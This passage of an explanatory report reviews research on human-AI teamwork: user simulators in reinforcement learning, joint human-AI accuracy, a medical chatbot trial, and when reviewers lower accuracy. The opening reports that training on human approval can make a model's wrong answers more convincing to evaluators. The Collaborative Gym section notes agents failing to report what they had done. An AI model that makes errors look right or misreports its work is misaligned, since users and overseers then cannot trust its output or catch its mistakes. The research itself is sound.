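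Training on users' acceptances can create a feedback loop. As obvious errors disappear, users have less reason to check, so they accept more of the hidden ones, and the company records those acceptances as successes for the next round of training. Researchers have found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them.

Users' approval can differ widely from a system's success. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent changes bookings and handles returns. An automatic check compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, the customer thought the agent had succeeded.

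Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the automatic check is too narrow, and the check does have known faults. Some of the customers may have been right, for example because the agent found another acceptable solution. But customers could not see the database, so if the agent said it had changed their booking but had changed the wrong one, they had no way to know. A company that trained its agent on customer ratings alone would reward both acceptable alternatives and unnoticed mistakes.

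Feedback from users can still carry information about accuracy. The larger of Peng and colleagues' two reward models scored 65.6% on a test of choosing factually correct answers, slightly above the best of eight established models (64.4%). The researchers trained it mainly on what people said and discarded most cases in which people said nothing, so unnoticed errors affected it less than they would affect a system that counts silence as success. A company can also have experts check a random sample of accepted suggestions to estimate how many are wrong.

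### Simulated users

Another limit of a log is that it shows how a person responded to one answer, but not how they would have responded to a clearer one. In reinforcement learning, an assistant tries many different answers, so training requires a user who can respond to each. Paying people to do this would be very expensive, so developers often use a *user simulator*, usually a language model instructed to play a person with a certain goal.

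In *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, Lin and Tomlin argue that user simulators differ from people in ways that leave gaps in what the assistant learns. One problem is that they know too much. A model playing a beginner in linear algebra understands any explanation at once, and may correct the teacher or prove a graduate-level theorem. Suppose a good explanation works for 80% of real students and a poor one for 30%. If both work every time on the simulated student, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach an AI tutor to choose the good one.

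Simulators can also use every detail of a long answer, whereas people lose track of long messages. A good assistant therefore has to be brief and put things in a helpful order, but such a simulator gives it no incentive to do either.

Simulated users are also too cooperative. Real patients leave out symptoms because they are embarrassed or don't realise that a symptom matters, and a good doctor learns to ask. A simulated patient reveals everything in its instructions without being asked, so an assistant gets no extra reward for asking questions. Similarly, a model told to buy a good espresso machine tends to accept the first reasonable one, while a real buyer might think about having to clean it every week. An assistant trained with such a simulated buyer doesn't learn to find out what people care about.

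Lin and Tomlin doubt that developers can write enough rules telling a simulator to hold information back. They also doubt that a weaker model would help, because its limitations don't match a person's. Their evidence is a handful of example conversations, and they did not train any assistants to test the argument. They concede that a simulator may only need to imitate the behaviour that matters for one task.

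### How simulators compare with people

Later studies support the complaint about eagerness. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customers, and up to 77.8% when general-purpose models did. Most of those models raised its success rate. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and polite ones in 15%, compared with 49%. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated one often supplied a full name, email address and order number.

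Simulated users can also be more patient with bad service than real people are. For *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), researchers at Google collected over 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one. A simulator given only written instructions stayed polite and patient with the confusing assistant. Simulators that used examples of real conversations showed more frustration with it, as people did, even though all the examples were conversations with the helpful assistant. A program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones still recognised nearly all the simulated ones.

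Most user simulators are models trained to be helpful assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue*, a Microsoft paper by Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), found that this training is hard to override. When GPT-4o played a user asking a multiple-choice question and the assistant said it didn't know, GPT-4o often answered the question itself. It stayed in its role only 39% of the time. The researchers trained their own model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 WildChat conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's, given a general statement of what the user wanted. It stayed in its role 94% of the time.

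Simulated users then asked GPT-4o to solve 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

Naous and colleagues present the lower score as the more realistic one, but no real people did these tasks, so the true figure is unknown. UserLM-8b passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. In 43.8% of conversations, it also added demands that the original task did not include, such as telling the assistant not to use certain built-in functions. GPT-4o did so in 1.1%. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but a simulator can do both too much.

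An agent's lower success rate with a simulated user does not by itself show that the simulation is more realistic. Zhou and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched people in their behaviour, their ratings and their effect on the agent's success. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and the best simulator 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in following detailed instructions. It was trained on general goals, so a test that requires a particular customer's details may suit it badly.

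Simulators don't always make a task look easier. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench.

| Agent's success rate | With simulated users | With people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderately difficult tasks | 60% | 39.0% |

The researchers chose the hardest tasks because the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated user. Some of those failures may have been bad luck, so a repeat with the same simulator would probably have gone a little better too. Bad luck in those attempts cannot explain the results on the moderately difficult tasks, where people did worse than the simulator.

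The simulator's results also matched those of Standard American English speakers more closely than those of African American Vernacular English speakers. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second. A developer who relied on simulated users could miss that the product works less well for some customers.

### Trying the trained assistants on people

All these studies compare simulators with people, but Lin and Tomlin's argument is about what an assistant learns from a simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by training copies of the same small assistant with reinforcement learning and changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on users'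 messages from WildChat. Other language models scored the practice conversations to provide the reward.

The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. At each turn, the participants chose the answer they preferred.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with user trained on real messages | Win rate against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
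|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. A developer who tested it only on that simulator would have overestimated how much it had improved for real users. People preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator in 57.3%. Both advantages were statistically significant but modest.

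Making the role-playing simulator more varied, for example by telling it to be impatient, helped on an automatic test but did not close the gap. Using a larger model to play the role brought no clear gain, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. This suggests that the role-playing simulator was limited by a lack of data about how people behave rather than by the model's capability.

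These results support Lin and Tomlin's claim that a poor simulator teaches an assistant habits that don't carry over to people. They are less informative about whether the assistant also fails to learn to explain or to ask questions. The assistants were small, all the tasks involved writing, and participants chose the answer they liked better, which is itself a form of approval. Some participants preferred an answer because it was longer or had bold headings. To test the claim about explanations, researchers could train AI tutors on different simulated students, have each tutor teach real students, and then give those students an exam without the tutor.

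## Judging the person and the AI together

Developers usually compare models by testing each one alone, even when people will be able to reject or correct the output. For that use, the more accurate model is not always the better choice. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and its users catch 20% of its errors, while model B is right 85% of the time and its users catch 80%. If users fix every error they catch and keep every right answer, the numbers of right results per 100 suggestions are:

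Model A: 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 92

Model B: 85 + 0.8 × 15 = 97

If A's errors stayed as hard to spot, A would have to be right more than 96% of the time to match B.

B's lead disappears if its users also change 6% of its right answers, about five, to wrong ones. B's users also have 12 errors to fix, compared with two for A's users, so an employer paying for their time might still prefer A.

### Errors that people can learn to expect

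People catch more of an AI system's errors when they know where it tends to go wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied users' *mental models* of an AI system, meaning their ideas about when it goes wrong. They called the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong its *error boundary*. People learned this boundary best when it was simple and consistent and the task had few features to track. Knowing the boundary improved how well the person and the AI performed together.

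When a program reads typed invoices correctly and always fails on handwritten ones, its errors are easy to predict, so the user can enter the handwritten ones themselves and accept the rest. If the program fails on only some handwritten invoices, depending on the supplier and the paper, the user may never work out the pattern.

An update can make what users have learned about an AI out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Choudhary, 2020), a student's summary of related research, explains that a more accurate version can lower joint performance if its behaviour no longer fits the user's mental model. Suppose the old invoice program makes 15 errors per 100 invoices, all on handwritten ones, and users catch 80% of those errors but never check typed invoices.

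| Version | Errors on handwritten invoices | Errors on typed invoices | Right alone | Right with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 15 | 0 | 85 | 97 |
| Update that also adds new errors | 5 | 5 | 90 | 94 |
| Update that only removes errors | 10 | 0 | 90 | 98 |

Both updates raise the program's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the first lowers the joint result by three because its new errors are in cases that nobody checks. The researchers proposed training new versions with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. Developers who do this may have to give up some accuracy.

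The idea is harder to apply to a language model, which handles thousands of kinds of task and may answer differently when a user rewords a question. Researchers also know little about which patterns of error people learn most easily. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared them.

### Training a model for its user

A developer could also train a model to maximise the joint result. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried this with a simple mathematical model of the user. For each case, the AI gives an answer and a confidence figure, and the user either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *β* points, and solving the case costs the user *λ* points of effort. If the user is right with probability *a* when working alone, a rational user accepts the AI's answer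 when its confidence is at least:

*a* − *λ* / (1 + *β*)

The main experiments assumed a user who was always right (*a* = 1), with *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5. This user accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is at least 75%, and earns 0.5 points by solving a case alone.

If training raises the AI's confidence in a right answer from 55% to 70%, the user will still ignore the answer, so the pair gains nothing. Raising it from 80% to 95% increases their expected earnings by 0.3 points. The usual training objective, *log loss*, is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. It falls more for the first improvement (0.24) than for the second (0.17), so it can direct training towards cases the user will redo anyway.

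Bansal and colleagues trained models directly on the expected score of the person and AI together, which rose in 10 of 12 tests. But when they counted the points the pair would actually have earned, the new models did worse in 9 of the 12, including all 8 tests on real data such as credit and hospital records. The expected score also goes up when the AI becomes more confident in right answers the user would have accepted anyway, which doesn't earn the pair any more points.

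In four of those eight tests, the pair earned 0.5 points per case, exactly what the user earns by ignoring the AI. The training had apparently lowered the AI's confidence too far for it to be useful. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data found some models that earned slightly more than the most accurate one, but ordinary training methods did not reliably find them. No people took part, and real users make mistakes and do not follow confidence figures as exactly as the tests assumed.

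### What the experiments show on average

To show complementary performance, an experiment has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

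To compare different tasks, they used *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) and corrects slightly for sample size. A *g* of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
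| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, on deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creating tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A study that leaves out the AI's own score can therefore report an improvement even when the AI would have done better without the person.

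Deciding tasks had a fixed set of options, while creating tasks asked for open-ended work such as a text or an image. The average gain for creating tasks came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI.

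Two tasks from one of the studies show why it matters whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Both tasks used the same interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's errors were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The pair could then have beaten its better member by about 15 points on the reviews and 14 on the birds. It actually scored 4 points below its better member on the reviews and 9 points above on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

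In over 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, so the average is weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work, such as those Lin proposed. Adding an explanation or a confidence figure made no significant difference, much as in the explanation experiments described earlier.

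The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps the one from 2024, so the results don't show that this gap has grown. Without eight unusual experiments, the gap shrinks to −0.20.

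Results were better in studies where the person and the AI divided the work, but those studies may have differed in other ways too. Studies with explanations also showed larger gains over the person working alone, possibly only because the explanations persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were.

Only 54 experiments in the new analysis measured the AI alone. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which often test outdated models. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 83% of the sampled decisions on which papers to include after a full reading. The new figures are therefore provisional, though they are consistent with an earlier analysis done by people.

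### A medical chatbot that did better without its users

In a typical decision task, the AI is given the case, but a patient who consults a chatbot has to describe it first. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial mentioned earlier, which included 1,298 members of the public.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Three groups of participants in the UK each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth group used their usual sources, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group gave 600 answers.

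| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using their usual sources were significantly better at naming a relevant condition than those using the models, with odds 1.76 times as high. The groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations between users and models, depending on the model, although the models identified one about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16 of them. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

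Fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition, so about half of the conversations in which one came up must have ended without it in the answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better at picking the right conditions than if they had chosen at random from the model's suggestions.

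The models' inconsistency also made this choice harder. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. It is hard for users to learn what to expect from a system that behaves like this.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may exaggerate how much accuracy fell when people used the AI. An answer counted as correct if it named any one of the relevant conditions, so a longer list was more likely to be correct, and many users named only one condition. The participants were also imagining an illness. A person with real symptoms may describe them more fully and have more reason to follow urgent advice, or may be too frightened to do either.

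The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well behind the best available. More medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem, because the models usually identified a relevant condition when given the full scenario. A newer model might do better with patients if it prompted them for missing symptoms and made clear which condition mattered most.

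Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper tests that developers use before releasing a medical chatbot. On exam questions about the same conditions, models scored over 80% in several cases where their users scored below 20%. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated patients' scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

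### Tests that put a user in the loop

Researchers have therefore built tests that score the result of a whole conversation. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. They collected 7,336 conversations in which people tried to answer these questions with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

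When the models answered alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average than the smaller model. When people answered with the models' help, its lead fell to 9 points, or to 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between the two might decide GPT-4o was not worth its extra cost.

The lead shrank partly because people changed the questions. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that the person using it got wrong. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Users often asked a related but different question or left out a necessary fact, as the participants in the medical study did.

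People also corrected some errors, especially with Llama, the weaker model. On questions with enough data, people using Llama did better than the model alone on 44% and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%.

When people answered first and then consulted a model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. If those rates applied to everyone, consulting a model would help anyone who was right less than 84% of the time on their own. Someone with 60% accuracy would rise to about 76% (0.9 × 60 + 0.54 × 40), while someone with 90% accuracy would fall to about 86%.

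ChatBench gives users a question with one right answer. Many requests for help depend instead on what the user wants. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (first released in 2023), built three tasks in which neither partner knows enough to decide alone:

- **Assignment.** Two partners match eight reviewers to eight papers. Each sees a random 40% of the scores for how well a reviewer suits a paper, so 48% of the scores are visible to only one partner (2 × 0.4 × 0.6).
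- **Planning.** A user with certain likes, dislikes and a budget plans a visit to three places in a city. The assistant can search a database of places but doesn't know the user's preferences.
- **Mediation.** An assistant books flights for two people who want to arrive at about the same time. It sees their work calendars but not their private ones, and doesn't know which meetings matter most.

Because the researchers generated the preferences, they could calculate how good each decision was. In the planning and mediation tasks, the score is:

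(value of the chosen plan − value of the worst plan) / (value of the best plan − value of the worst plan)

If the worst trip is worth 2 points, the best 17 and the chosen one 14, the score is (14 − 2)/(17 − 2), or 80%. This score is more informative than recording only whether the user accepted a trip, because a user may accept a mediocre trip without knowing a better one exists.

Pairs of people scored about 90% on the assignment and planning tasks and close to 100% on the mediation task, typically in about eight minutes. When GPT-3 played the assistant for 13 participants, the conversations were longer and the scores were lower. GPT-3 invented flights, kept proposing similar plans and ignored statements such as "I cannot make any flights on Friday". Its questions about preferences were also too vague to narrow the choice.

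Those results are out of date, since current models are far better at arithmetic, searching databases and following instructions. The scoring method is still useful for checking whether an assistant asks about the things that would change the decision.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets a person and an agent edit the same document or data notebook, and either can act or send a message at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the literature review for a research paper.

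The researchers first tested the agents with a simulated user and limited the number of steps. On travel planning, agents that could talk to the user finished less often than agents working alone, but the plans they finished were better. The table multiplies the completion rate by the quality of the finished plans, so an unfinished plan counts as zero.

| Travel planning with a simulated user | Agent alone: finished × quality | With the user: finished × quality |
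|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% × 0.591 = 0.52 | 73.5% × 0.667 = 0.49 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98.0% × 0.615 = 0.60 | 85.3% × 0.703 = 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% × 0.577 = 0.57 | 94.1% × 0.682 = 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% × 0.646 = 0.48 | 70.6% × 0.707 = 0.50 |

By this measure, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly gained from working with the user.

The results were much better with real people, who made sure every task was finished. In 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o, participants preferred the joint result to the agent's solo result in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for writing. However, the agent working alone saw only the initial request, so it could not learn the person's preferences. Participants may also have favoured work they had helped to produce.

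Shao and colleagues did not measure how well people did without the agent, so their experiment shows that the pair beat the AI alone but cannot show complementary performance, which requires the pair to beat the person alone as well. The agents also worked poorly with people by today's standards. They communicated badly in 65% of the sessions, for example by failing to report what they had done.

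### When adding a person lowers accuracy

As models improve, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The reviewer raises accuracy only if:

(1 − *p*) × *d* > *p* × *f*

The table assumes a reviewer who fixes half of the model's errors. It shows the largest share of the model's right answers the reviewer can make wrong before the review adds more errors than it removes.

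| Model's accuracy | Highest share of right answers the reviewer can spoil |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% |

The 2024 meta-analysis found the largest losses when the AI was stronger than the person, and Bean and colleagues cite two medical examples. In one study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In another, doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors did with or without its help.

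If a model is much more accurate than the people who review its output, keeping those reviewers has to be justified by something other than average accuracy, such as the responsibility and goals in Lin's conditions. A judge responsible for a prison sentence, for example, needs the time and information to disagree with the program, because a judge who approves everything mainly protects the people who built or bought it.

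People also have to say what they want. No model can plan a good holiday without the traveller's preferences, and the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study could not diagnose a patient who left out the main symptom. The models scored 94.9% on complete scenarios written by doctors, which a real patient doesn't have. This is a reason to involve people at the start and when the goal changes, but not to have them check every answer.

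A review that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile if it catches rare but serious errors. Suppose a model gets ten of 1,000 cases wrong, and one of those errors does as much damage as 100 ordinary ones. A reviewer changes 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, which adds about 20 ordinary errors. If the reviewer catches half of the model's errors, the review prevents damage equal to 54.5 ordinary errors on average, more than it adds. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, the review prevents damage equal to only about 15 ordinary errors, less than it adds.

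The same reviewer could check only the 50 cases where an error would do the most damage. If the serious error is among them, the reviewer on average changes about one right answer to a wrong one and still prevents as much damage as nearly 14 ordinary errors would cause.
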